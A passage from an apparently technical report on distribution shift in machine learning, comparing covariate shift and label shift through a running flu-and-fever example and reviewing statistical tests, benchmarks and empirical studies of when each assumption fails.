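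It is tempting to conclude that 80% of the target children have flu, which is the answer under label shift. But covariate shift fits the same temperatures. A child at 39 °C would then have an 88% chance of flu, as in the source, and averaging such chances over the target's temperatures gives a flu rate of about 67%. The two assumptions also imply different error rates for most rules that diagnose flu above a set temperature:

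| Rule for diagnosing flu | Error in the source | Error in the target, under covariate shift | Error in the target, under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 37 °C | 26.1% | 22.8% | 11.8% |
| Over 38 °C | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Over 39 °C | 26.1% | 29.5% | 40.5% |

Garg and colleagues state that the two target errors differ for every predictor, but the 38 °C rule is a counterexample. The last line of their derivation contains a sign error. With the sign corrected, the error under covariate shift minus the error under label shift is

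(α − β) × [D(flu) − D(no flu)]

where α and β are the lower curve's shares of the source and the target, here 0.5 and 0.2. D(flu) is the integral of φ₁(x) φ₂(x) / P(x) over the temperatures at which the rule predicts flu, φ₁ and φ₂ being the two bell curves, and D(no flu) is the same integral over the remaining temperatures. The integrand is largest where a child could easily belong to either group. The errors therefore agree when a rule divides the ambiguous cases evenly, as the 38 °C rule does. Every other threshold gives two different errors, so the correction doesn't affect their main conclusion. A method that estimates accuracy correctly under one assumption will generally be wrong under the other.

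Garg and colleagues accept that their own method, average thresholded confidence, must also fail on some shifts. The method finds the confidence level below which the share of source cases equals the source error rate. It then estimates the target error as the share of target cases below that same level. On a range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But for the 39 °C rule, it would give the same estimate whether the true error was 29.5% or 40.5%.

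### What unlabelled data can refute

*Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) explains that, under label shift, the source and target features must be mixtures of the same class distributions in different proportions. In the source, 90% of children with flu and 30% of the others have a fever, so under label shift any other clinic's fever rate must lie between 30% and 90%. If only 20% of its children had a fever, the equation for the flu rate would give −17%, and we could reject label shift without testing anybody for flu.

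In a small sample, a low fever rate could still be due to chance. If the true rate were 30%, the lowest that label shift allows, the probability of seeing a rate of 20% or lower would be less than 2% in a sample of 100 children but about 24% in a sample of 20.

More features make label shift easier to refute. Suppose that 70% of children with flu and 20% of the others have a cough. Under label shift, a clinic with a 60% fever rate must have a flu rate of 50%, and so a cough rate of 45%. If the clinic found coughs in 30% of children, label shift would be false, even though a 60% fever rate and a 30% cough rate are each compatible with it on their own. In general, when there are k labels, the feature distributions possible under label shift have at most k − 1 degrees of freedom, however many features the clinic records.

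Passing such a check doesn't confirm label shift. In the temperature example, the target is an exact mixture of the source curves, so label shift would pass with any amount of data, even if covariate shift were true.

Lipton and colleagues proposed a version of the check for features such as images. After estimating the weights Q(y) / P(y) by black box shift estimation, they weight the source cases and ask whether the weighted features resemble the target's. They measure the resemblance with a kernel, k, a function that scores how similar two cases are. The discrepancy is

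‖ (1/n) Σ ŵ(yᵢ) k(φ(xᵢ), ·) − (1/m) Σ k(φ(x′ⱼ), ·) ‖²

where xᵢ and yᵢ come from the n source cases, x′ⱼ from the m target cases, ŵ is the estimated weight, and φ is an optional summary of the features. If label shift is roughly true, the discrepancy should be about as large as the error we expect from sampling and from estimating the weights. With fever and cough as features, the weighted source data would have a 45% cough rate against the target's 30%, and the discrepancy would be too large.

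If φ keeps only the predicted label, the check can detect almost nothing, because black box shift estimation chooses the weights to make the frequencies of predicted labels match. The comparison needs information that wasn't used to estimate the weights.

A second test from Lipton and colleagues compares the frequencies of predicted labels in the source and the target. It relies on the label-shift assumption to detect a change in label frequencies, so it can't test the assumption itself, although *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes it as a test for label shift. Without the assumption, a difference shows only that the features have changed somehow. When Lipton and colleagues removed half the 5s from a source set of handwritten digits, the test detected the change more often than a kernel test that compared the images directly.

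Covariate shift has no comparable check, because any target feature distribution Q(x) can be combined with the source's P(y|x) to satisfy the assumption. Unlabelled data can reveal a lack of overlap, for example if many target children have temperatures above any in the source. We couldn't learn from the source data what to predict for those children, but this wouldn't show that P(y|x) had changed for anyone else.

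### Tests that use target labels

A few labels can show which assumption is more plausible, even when unlimited unlabelled data can't. Suppose the second clinic is sure that one of the two assumptions holds, but not which, and tests 20 feverish children for flu. Each child has a 75% chance of a positive result under label shift and a 42.9% chance under covariate shift. The probability of 14 or more positives is 79% under label shift and about 1% under covariate shift.

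Usually both assumptions could be false, so we need to test each separately. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh et al., 2021) describes covariate shift as a conditional independence: among cases pooled from both populations, once we know a case's features, knowing its population gives no further information about its label. Label shift is the same condition with features and label exchanged. The tests differ in difficulty because a label often has only a few values, whereas the features may have infinitely many.

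With few classes, we can test label shift by comparing source and target features within each class. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends such tests for medical AI but warns that they need enough labelled cases in every class. The number needed can vary widely between classes. If covariate shift holds in the flu example, 47% of target children without flu have a fever, up from 30% in the source. If the clinic treats the source rates as known, it needs about 60 children without flu for an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual 5% significance level. Among children with flu, the rate rises only from 90% to 94.9%, and detecting that takes about 250 of them.

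We can test covariate shift just as directly if the only feature is whether a child has a fever, by comparing flu rates among feverish children and again among the rest. The problem is much harder if the feature is the child's exact temperature. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, studied tests of conditional independence given a continuous variable. They proved that if a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever continuous distribution satisfies the hypothesis, then it has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given violation, at any sample size. This is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. They note that the theorem covers tests of whether two conditional distributions are equal, so it applies to covariate shift.

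Suppose we could measure temperatures to unlimited decimal places, and a child had flu exactly when the tenth decimal was odd. If odd digits were more common in the target population, a larger share of children at around 39 °C would have flu there. P(y|x) would be the same in both populations, but it would seem to have changed to anyone who read the thermometer to one decimal place. A test that examined the tenth decimal would detect this pattern, but the pattern could instead lie in any other digit or follow a more complicated rule, and no finite sample can rule out every possibility. A test that avoids false alarms for all such patterns must also miss real changes in P(y|x). Ben-David's objection to covariate shift relies on the same kind of hidden rule.

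A test is possible only if we exclude such patterns in advance. Shah and Peters do this by assuming that regressions can learn the relevant averages well enough. For covariate shift, their method would use one regression to predict the label from the features and another to predict which population a case came from, also from the features, then check whether the residuals are correlated. The false-alarm rate is correct in large samples if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n and some milder conditions hold. Even then, the test can miss a change in P(y|x) that raises the chance of flu at some temperatures and lowers it at others, because the effects can cancel.

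Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, test whether the whole distribution of y given x is the same in source and target. They estimate the ratio of the source conditional to the target conditional, P(y|x) / Q(y|x), then rank each labelled target case by this ratio among a separate batch of source cases, weighted to allow for the change in features. If covariate shift holds, the target case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the assumption fails, target cases tend to rank low, because their labels are more typical of the target than of the source. The test requires each population to contain whatever features occur in the other. It also needs accurate weights, since errors in them can cause false alarms.

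Estimating such ratios is difficult when there are many features. In *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead train a generator on each population to produce random labels for given features. They give the source generator the target's features and compare its labels with the target's real ones, then do the same in the other direction. The hypothesis is again that P(y|x) = Q(y|x), and the test still needs overlap. When the hypothesis holds, the main effects of the two generators' errors cancel, so each error only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). That rate is modest, but requiring it still assumes that the relation between features and labels can be learned.

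A clinic may care less about P(y|x) than about whether its correction for covariate shift works. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) describes a test of the correction that needs a small labelled sample from the target. It compares the distribution of a predictor's errors in that sample with their distribution in the source, after weighting the source cases by Q(x) / P(x). The hypothesis is that covariate shift holds and the weights are right, so rejection shows that at least one of these is false, but not which. If the labelled target sample is much smaller than the source sample, the size of the target sample determines how small a discrepancy the test can detect.

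Passing doesn't establish either part, as Pournaderi points out, because P(y|x) can change without changing the error rate. Under covariate shift, the rule "fever means flu" would have an error rate of 35.7% in the target. If the chance of flu had also risen to 50% among feverish children and 14.2% among the rest, the rule would miss more cases of flu and raise fewer false alarms, but its error rate would still be 35.7%.

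### Sequential tests

A hospital that receives labels one at a time may want to test after each new patient. With an ordinary test, repeated looks at the data make false alarms increasingly likely. Many sequential tests avoid this by treating the evidence as a series of bets against the hypothesis, starting with 1 unit. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, meaning the expected gain is zero, and the chance that the total ever exceeds 20 units is at most 5%. The hospital can therefore check the total after every patient and reject the hypothesis when the total passes 20.

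These tests examine different hypotheses. *WATCH* (2025) comes closest to a sequential test of covariate shift, by checking whether each new labelled case is unusual compared with weighted source cases. Its hypothesis, like Pournaderi's, is that covariate shift holds and the estimated weights are accurate, so an alarm could mean that P(y|x) has changed or that the features have changed in a way the weights don't reflect.

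*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) starts with a correction chosen in advance, perhaps from expert knowledge. Each new label multiplies the bettor's money by the probability the corrected predictor gave that label, divided by the probability the original predictor gave it. For the children, the label-shift correction raises a feverish child's chance of flu from 42.9% to 75%. Each feverish child therefore multiplies the money by 1.75 if they have flu and by 0.44 if they don't. If label shift holds and half the children have flu, the total should pass 20 after about 19 children.

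The test's hypothesis is that the original predictor's probabilities are right. Rejecting it supports the correction over no correction, but Choi warns that it doesn't show the correction is exactly right. It also doesn't show that label shift holds. When 60% of children have a fever, the money grows in the long run if more than 38.6% of all the children have flu, however flu relates to fever. If half the children with a fever and half of those without one had flu, the test would still support the correction, but label shift would be false, because only 60% of children with flu would have a fever rather than the 90% that label shift requires.

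The corresponding method for covariate shift doesn't need target labels. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) checks whether weights fixed in advance make the source features match the target's closely enough. It assumes that P(y|x) is stable, so a successful result doesn't confirm the assumption that justifies using the weights.

*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) adds unlabelled cases to a small number of labelled ones to make a sequential test more powerful. One version of the test assumes label shift and tests whether the label frequencies differ from a reference. The other assumes that the feature distribution is unchanged and tests whether P(y|x) differs. This second version excludes the changes in features that the clinic is trying to allow for, so it is not a test of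 covariate shift.

Other methods detect a shift without identifying its kind. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, compare incoming observations with a fixed reference sample and raise an alarm when the distribution changes. They also derive an upper bound on the power of any such test that makes no assumptions about the distribution and uses a reference sample of fixed size.

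Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, look only for shifts that make a predictor less accurate. They train a second model to flag cases where the predictor is likely to have a large error, then monitor how many target cases it flags. Since they have no target labels, they have to assume that cases flagged by mistake, where the error is actually small, do not make up a larger share of all cases in the target than in the source. In their experiments on realistic data, any violations of this assumption were small.

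The children show what can happen when this assumption fails. Suppose a crude version of the method flags every feverish child, because the rule "fever means flu" makes most of its errors on feverish children. Under label shift, the rule's error falls from 26% in the source to 20% in the target, but the share of children flagged rises from 42% to 60%, which wrongly suggests that the rule has become less accurate. The share flagged rises because more of the children have both fever and flu. The rule diagnoses these children correctly, but the method flags them anyway, and they go from 18% to 45% of all children.

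## How often do the assumptions fail in real data?

The second clinic can't tell which assumption holds because it hasn't tested anyone for flu. Researchers who have labels from both populations can check. In the census, traffic and hospital records they have studied, P(y|x) often changes enough to make predictors worse, so the covariate shift assumption fails. The evidence on label shift is harder to interpret because the main benchmark for it changes the label frequencies artificially.

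Only natural shifts, such as the difference between two states or two years, can show how often an assumption fails. Researchers also construct shifts, for example by resampling a dataset to include more young people. Constructed shifts are useful for checking a method, but their design determines in advance which assumption holds.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

A predictor can lose accuracy because the target contains more of the cases it finds difficult, or because the relation between features and labels has changed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, showed how to measure the two parts separately. We can compare P(y|x) with Q(y|x) only at feature values that occur in both populations, so they define an artificial shared population whose features have the distribution

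S(x) ∝ P(x) Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

The shared feature distribution has high density only where P(x) and Q(x) are both large. The method starts with the predictor's error in the source. It first replaces the source feature distribution with the shared one, then replaces the source's P(y|x) with the target's Q(y|x), and finally replaces the shared feature distribution with the target's. The change in error at the middle step is due to the shift in y given x, and the changes at the other two steps are due to the shift in x. As with importance weights, the weights needed to match the shared distribution come from a classifier trained to tell source cases from target cases.

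For the clinic's children, 51% of the shared population has a fever. The rule "fever means flu" then gives these results:

| Error of the rule "fever means flu" | If covariate shift holds | If label shift holds |
|---|---|---|
| In the source | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Change due to x, source to shared | +4.9 points | +4.9 points |
| Change due to y given x | 0 | −12.0 points |
| Change due to x, shared to target | +4.8 points | +1.1 points |
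| In the target | 35.7% | 20.0% |

Label shift changes P(y|x), so this method counts it as a change in y given x. If that part is large, it is evidence against covariate shift, but label shift may still hold. Cai and colleagues point out that we can measure label shift by using y in place of x in the calculation. The middle step then compares error rates within each true class, and the difference is zero if P(x|y) hasn't changed.

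### Census and traffic data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the method to five datasets. Three came from the US census and two from traffic records. They trained predictors in one place or year and tested them in another, then selected seven pairs to show a wide range of shifts:

| Prediction task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Part due to y given x |
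|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $50,000 or more | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Whether a person has moved house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severity of a traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York State, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
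| Income of $50,000 or more | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The first six examples are natural. Liu and colleagues constructed the last by reversing the proportions of younger and older people, because they wanted an example dominated by changes in x. In the natural examples, changes in y given x cause most of the drop in performance between places, but little of the drop between years in New York.

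The paper also summarises a larger set of 169 pairs. It attributes the drop in accuracy mainly to changes in y given x in 80% of them in the introduction, but in 87.2% in the results section. It also describes the 169 both as the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points and as all possible pairs in its settings. If the percentages leave out pairs with smaller drops, they could overstate how often covariate shift fails, since the assumption may hold more often where predictors transfer well.

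Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features explain many of these failures. When the income predictor was moved from California to Puerto Rico, it did badly for college-educated people in jobs such as management and teaching. Many of these jobs require communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers added a census feature for how well each person speaks English. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. Among people with the same level of English, income seems to depend on the other features in much the same way in both places. Adding the feature made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota.

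Covariate shift comes closer to holding in some older tests. Before building their own benchmark, Liu and colleagues examined five popular datasets by training on the largest demographic group and testing on the smallest. In one of them, the source was white men and the target was non-white women. They used a measure called relative regret:

(target error of the source-trained predictor) / (lowest possible target error) − 1

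Relative regret separates the error caused by using the wrong predictor from the error no predictor could avoid. Suppose the flu clinic predicts "no flu" for every child. Under covariate shift, its error rises from 20% in the source to 27.1% in the target, but no other rule based on fever does better there, so its relative regret is zero. In the five older datasets, relative regret was small, which suggests P(y|x) was similar across the demographic groups. Conclusions drawn from those datasets may therefore not apply to moves between states or countries.

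Liu and colleagues expect y given x to change less for images and text, because people usually assign the labels by looking at the input, which contains most of the information they need. Castro and colleagues gave a similar reason for treating a dermatologist's label as causal.

The result also depends on what we count as the features. Cai and colleagues studied a natural shift in satellite images, where the source images were from before 2013 and the target images were from 2016 onwards, with a different mix of regions. They used the outputs of a neural network's second-to-last layer as features. With ordinary training, changes in these features accounted for most of the drop in performance. They then tried domain-adversarial training, which trains a network to produce features that look alike in the source and the target. This reduced the part of the drop due to the features but increased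 the part due to changes in y given x, and the network did no better in the target. Making the feature distributions match can hide differences needed for prediction.

### Other tests of covariate shift

According to the causal reading, if the features cause the label, P(y|x) will stay the same when the distribution of the features changes. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found that causal techniques didn't improve predictions in new domains on any of the many tabular datasets it examined. It concludes that these datasets are unlikely to satisfy the theory's assumptions. A causal relation can also depend on something the data doesn't record. For example, income in Puerto Rico appears to depend on language.

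Psychology allows a more controlled test, because different laboratories sometimes repeat the same experiment. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 such studies, covering 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, it used the results at one to predict the result at the other, after adjusting for differences in features such as age, gender, education and political ideology. If covariate shift held, the adjusted prediction intervals should have contained the true result about as often as intended. They contained it less often, even though the laboratories had tried to follow the same procedure.

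Jin and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of welfare-to-work experiments by Lu and colleagues, in which differences in participants' features explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. In an earlier study of repeated experiments, Kern and colleagues (2016) found that adjustment gave the right answer on average across sites. This result seems more favourable, but errors at individual sites can cancel in an average, and someone applying a result at one site would still face the error there.

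In the same data, after Jin and colleagues put the two kinds of shift on a common scale, the change in outcomes given features was often smaller than the change in features. Researchers can estimate the change in features from unlabelled target data, so this pattern could help them estimate how wide their prediction intervals should be. Intervals based on it contained the true result as often as intended and were much narrower than intervals that allowed for the worst case. This result doesn't contradict the limit that Garg and colleagues proved, because the method also assumes that the next pair of sites will resemble past ones. Jin and colleagues expect the pattern to hold when two sites differ in many small, accidental ways, but they warn against relying on it when one study recruits students and the next recruits only middle-aged people.

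### Work since 2025

More recent work tries to identify which features are involved in a shift and to measure shifts in more situations. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) tried to repair real drops in accuracy by reweighting the source data for covariate shift or label shift. Reweighting recovered at most 15% of the drop and sometimes made predictions worse. In one case, a correction that used only six features recovered the whole drop. The paper concludes that neither covariate shift nor label shift alone can explain the losses. It also compared states in census income data and identified 87 cases in which it judged that P(y|x) had changed and a model trained in one state underperformed in another.

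The failure of reweighting is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper says there were probably too few data for the weights to work well. Even with perfect weights, a drop caused entirely by covariate shift may be impossible to repair. For example, predicting "no flu" for every child gets 7.1 points worse under covariate shift, and reweighting recovers none of this because that predictor is already the best available. The success of the six-feature correction is more informative, since changing the predictor can't recover accuracy that was unattainable in the target.

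Measuring the change in P(y|x) is also difficult when overlap is poor. Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that P(y|x) can take any value where x never occurs in the source. The average change over the whole target is then undefined. Cai and colleagues avoid this by comparing the populations only where they overlap, so their method can't measure change in the rest of the target.

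Chen and Xia instead match source cases with similar target cases, using a technique called optimal transport. It finds the matching that minimises the average distance between the features in each pair, with a small penalty that spreads the matches out and ensures a unique answer. The average distance, plus this penalty, measures the shift in x. Their measure of the shift in y given x is

E[ W₁( P(y | x_S), Q(y | x_T) ) ]

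where x_S and x_T are the features of a matched source and target case, and W₁ is the distance between their two label distributions. Matching makes this well defined without overlap, and Chen and Xia proved that they can estimate it from finite samples. Together, the two measures give an upper limit on how much worse a predictor can do in the target, provided that neither its output nor the way we score errors changes too abruptly.

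However, the measure can be positive even when covariate shift holds. Suppose it holds for the children at the two clinics. Since 42% of source children and 60% of target children have a fever, 18% of the matched pairs must join a source child without a fever to a target child with one. Their chances of flu are 3.4% and 42.9%. If we ignore the small penalty, the measure is 18% of the difference, or 7.1 points, although P(y|x) is the same at both clinics. The measure can help bound a predictor's loss of accuracy, but a positive value doesn't show that covariate shift has failed.

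### Evidence about label shift

The studies that divide the loss of accuracy between changes in x and changes in y given x can't show how often label shift fails, because they count label shift as a change in y given x. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* compared predictors on 15 tasks from areas such as finance, education and healthcare. Predictors lost more accuracy when the label frequencies had changed more. This is consistent with label shift but doesn't establish it, because label frequencies usually change under covariate shift too.

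There are good reasons to doubt that P(x|y) stays exactly the same. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Covid-19, where the treatment, the ages of infected people and the virus itself changed along with the proportion of positive tests. The benchmark tests "relaxed label shift", in which the label frequencies can change by any amount and P(x|y) by a limited amount.

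Garg and colleagues started with 14 datasets of images, text and tables, from which they formed 56 source-target pairs. The pairs included tumour slides from different hospitals, satellite images from different periods and census records from different states. The changes in P(x|y) came from natural differences like these and from constructed ones, such as artificially corrupted photographs. In most pairs, the source and target had almost the same label frequencies, so the researchers resampled the target to change them. They used five levels of severity, including no change, and two random draws at each level, which made 560 shifts.

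They then compared 13 methods for adapting a predictor to unlabelled target data, training more than 30,000 models. Many of the methods beat an ordinary source-trained predictor when the label frequencies changed little or not at all. With the most severe changes, every popular method except Noisy Student generally did worse than no adaptation. Changes in label frequencies are a problem for methods that make source and target features look alike. If 20% of source children and 50% of target children have flu, the two feature distributions can match only if some target children with flu look like source children without it.

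Two simple fixes helped:

- **Resampling:** balance the classes in the source data, and use the current predictor's guesses to balance them approximately in the target data before each round of training.
- **Reweighting:** estimate the target's label frequencies with a label-shift method, then use them to correct the finished predictor's probabilities.

Together, the two fixes often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 points when the label frequencies had changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when they hadn't. Ordinary methods with both fixes also beat methods designed for this problem. No method was best everywhere. For text, the best overall was the ordinary source-trained predictor with reweighting alone.

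The second fix is surprising because it relies on an assumption that the benchmark deliberately breaks. Suppose that 80% of target children with flu have a fever instead of 90%, and the rate among other children is still 30%. If half the target children have flu, 55% have a fever, and the label-shift estimate of the flu rate is 42%. This is too low, but much closer to 50% than the source rate of 20% is. If the flu rate is still 20%, the estimate is 17%, so the correction makes a correct rate wrong. Garg and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which reweighting slightly harmed a few methods when the label frequencies had barely changed but helped them when the change was severe.

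These results show that label-shift corrections can be useful when label shift holds only roughly. They don't show how often this happens in real data, because Garg and colleagues chose the label frequencies themselves and didn't measure how much P(x|y) changed. In their experiments, the choice of when to stop training also changed accuracy by about 2 points for images and 8 for tabular data, and someone without target labels can't be sure of choosing the best stopping point.

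Doctors call it a spectrum effect when a test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) or specificity (the share without it who test negative) varies with the kind of patient tested. Fever as a sign of flu varies this way between the flu clinic's children and adults. If another clinic had the same 20% flu rate in both age groups but 80% children instead of 50%, its fever rate would be 37.6%. A label-shift estimate based on the first clinic's overall sensitivity and specificity would put flu at 32%, and the second clinic would wrongly report an outbreak because its patients were younger.

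### Where the drops are concentrated

An average can hide large changes in part of the population. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, looked for such changes in the records of more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They tried to predict 242 outcomes, including diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and medical procedures. For each outcome, they trained one model on a year's data and another on the previous year's, then compared the two models on data from the later year. If the newer model did significantly better, they counted the task as shifted.

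Unlike a drop in accuracy, an advantage for the newer model suggests that P(y|x) has changed, because covariate shift alone doesn't make a correct model outdated. The newer model may also have an advantage if the older one was too simple or had seen too few cases of some kind. Of 1,010 combinations of outcome and year, 9.7% showed a shift in the whole population. The much higher failure rates in the census data are mostly for moves between places, while these models were only a year old.

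Ji and colleagues searched each task for an affected subgroup and found one in 93.0% of them. This figure is less informative than it looks, because the search could use the outcome to define the subgroup. In their example, doctors start screening for cancer at 45 instead of 50, and the affected subgroup is people aged 45 to 50 who receive a cancer diagnosis. A hospital can't identify that subgroup before it knows the diagnoses. One model can also do better on such a subgroup without any real shift. If the newer model predicts a slightly higher cancer risk for everyone, its predictions will be closer to the truth for everyone who turns out to have cancer.

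Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, avoid this problem by defining subgroups only by features. They search for the worst affected subgroup in one part of the data and test it on the rest, so that a chance result in the first part doesn't count as evidence. They test separately for harm from changes in x and from changes in y given x. An expert must decide beforehand how large a subgroup and how large a drop in performance would matter.

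In one of their two natural case studies, on public health insurance, they trained a model in Nebraska and used it in Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7 points lower. In a subgroup containing 50.6% of the Louisiana data, accuracy was 19.4 points lower, and the test attributed a significant part of this drop to a change in y given x. Covariate shift therefore failed most seriously for about half the population, although accuracy also fell by about 8 points for everyone else if the subgroup was equally common in Nebraska.

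The contrast was sharper in their second study, which predicted whether patients would have an unplanned return to hospital. Overall accuracy fell by 6.1 points when they moved a model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. It fell by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the target patients. If that subgroup made up the same share of patients at both hospitals, it accounts for the entire average drop. Two case studies can't establish how common this pattern is, especially since the method looks for the worst affected subgroup.

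Singh and colleagues traced part of the hospital's problem to the number of times each patient had visited an emergency department. The tests flagged this feature for changes both in x and in y given x, which suggested that its definition might have changed. The two hospitals had in fact extracted the number from their records differently. After Singh and colleagues corrected this, changes in x no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

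A difference in how clinics record data can break both assumptions even when their patients are identical. In the earlier example, half the children have flu, with an average temperature of 39 °C, and the rest average 37 °C. If one clinic records a fever when the temperature is above 38 °C, 84% of its children with flu have a recorded fever, and 84% of its children with a recorded fever have flu. If the other clinic uses a threshold of 37.5 °C, these figures are 93% and 75%.

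## What changes when an assumption holds only within each segment?

Suppose again that 80% of the second clinic's patients are children instead of 50%, and nothing changes within either age group. Assuming label shift gives an estimated flu rate of 32%, as before, and assuming covariate shift gives 23%, but the true rate is still 20%. Both calculations count some of the children's extra fevers as flu. If both clinics record age, making either assumption separately for children and for adults avoids this error.

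An assumption about what happens inside each segment can take several forms, all of which let the proportions of the segments change:

- Segment-mix shift: Q(x, y|s) = P(x, y|s), with importance weight w(s) = Q(s) / P(s).
- Within-segment covariate shift: Q(y|x, s) = P(y|x, s), with weight w(x, s) = Q(x, s) / P(x, s).
- Within-segment label shift: Q(x|y, s) = P(x|y, s), with weight w(y, s) = Q(y, s) / P(y, s).

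Each weight is the full ratio Q(x, y, s) / P(x, y, s) after the unchanged factor cancels. Segment-mix shift holds at the clinic with 80% children, so each child in the source data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and each adult gets 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, whatever their temperature or diagnosis.

Segment-mix shift satisfies both within-segment assumptions. Conversely, if both assumptions hold and every combination of feature and label occurs in every segment, only the mix of segments can have changed. This follows from applying the earlier Bayes' rule argument to each segment.

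Wilkins-Reeves, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply Robust Estimation for Local Distribution Shifts with Multiple Domains*, call the within-segment assumptions local covariate shift and local label shift. They give the example of flu in children and adults, where the chance of catching flu changes from one season to the next by different amounts in the two age groups, while the symptoms of flu in each group stay the same.

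"Subpopulation shift" can be confused with segment-mix shift. *ProME* (2026) describes it as a change in the proportions of groups whose own distributions may stay fixed, and the paper's benchmarks define each group by its label and another attribute. In a well-known example, most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand. The groups are cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If only their proportions change, the distribution of images given the animal and the background stays fixed, but camels may become more common among the pictures with grass. In this report's terms, this is within-segment label shift, with the background as the segment, rather than segment-mix shift.

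### How the within-segment and pooled assumptions are related

Within-segment covariate shift is ordinary covariate shift with s added to the features. If x′ is the pair (x, s), covariate shift on x′ means Q(y|x′) = P(y|x′), which is the definition given above. Everything that holds for covariate shift therefore carries over. The true probabilities P(y|x, s) need no correction, and unlabelled data still can't refute the assumption.

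Label shift doesn't work this way. The distribution of features and segment given the label splits into two factors:

P(x, s|y) = P(s|y) P(x|y, s)

Label shift on (x, s) fixes P(x, s|y). Summing over x shows that P(s|y) is also fixed, and dividing by P(s|y) shows the same for P(x|y, s). So label shift on (x, s) implies within-segment label shift. The converse is false, because within-segment label shift allows P(s|y) to change. For example, suppose there are equal numbers of children and adults, and the flu rate rises from 20% to 50% among children but stays at 20% among adults. The share of flu patients who are children then rises from 50% to 71%, so label shift on fever and age fails, but within-segment label shift can still hold.

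Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, give a causal reason to prefer the weaker assumption. Medical features often include both demographic facts and symptoms. Label shift on all the features has no causal justification because a disease doesn't cause a patient's age, and covariate shift has none because symptoms don't cause the disease. Once we condition on age, the remaining features are symptoms, which the disease does cause, so label shift has a causal justification within each age group.

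These relations all assume that s is one of the features. Pooled covariate shift and pooled label shift are different assumptions because they concern x alone. The within-segment assumptions don't imply the pooled ones, as the clinic with 80% children shows. The pooled assumptions don't imply the within-segment ones either, because changes in different segments can cancel out in the pooled data.

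For label shift, suppose half of the flu patients are children in both populations. In the source, 90% of children with flu and 60% of adults with flu have a fever. In the target, the rates are 80% and 70%, so the pooled rate is still 75%. If nothing changes among patients without flu, label shift holds in the pooled population but fails within each age group.

The same can happen with covariate shift. Of 1,000 source patients, 210 are feverish children, 90 of them with flu, and 100 are feverish adults, 60 of them with flu. If the target had the same numbers of feverish children and adults, but 100 of the children and 50 of the adults had flu, the pooled rate among feverish patients would still be 150 out of 310, or 48.4%. A segment-blind predictor would remain calibrated, but a segment-aware one would give feverish children too low a chance of flu and feverish adults too high a chance.

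### Identification when both populations record the segments

If both populations record s, we can treat each segment as a separate problem. For within-segment covariate shift, the only extra requirement is overlap in every segment. For example, if all the source patients with a fever are children, we can't use the data to estimate how likely a feverish adult is to have flu.

For within-segment label shift, every label that occurs in a segment of the target must also occur in that segment of the source. Without any source adults who had flu, for example, we couldn't learn how often flu causes a fever in adults. The distributions P(x|y, s) for the different labels must also be linearly independent in every segment. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* then recovers the label frequencies by solving the confusion-matrix equations separately for each segment:

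Σ Q(y|s) P(ŷ = j | y, s) = Q(ŷ = j | s)

where ŷ is the predicted label, the sum runs over the true labels y, and there is one equation for each predicted label j. Averaging the solutions over the segments, weighted by Q(s), gives the target's overall label frequencies.

With K classes, pooled label shift leaves K − 1 unknowns, since the label frequencies must add up to one. Within-segment label shift leaves K − 1 in each segment. If patients can have flu, a cold or neither, and come from 10 hospitals, there are 20 unknowns instead of 2. Each hospital's share of patients can be estimated from the unlabelled data, so it isn't another unknown. The number of equations grows with the number of unknowns, so the extra unknowns don't prevent identification, but each hospital's label frequencies must be estimated from its own patients.

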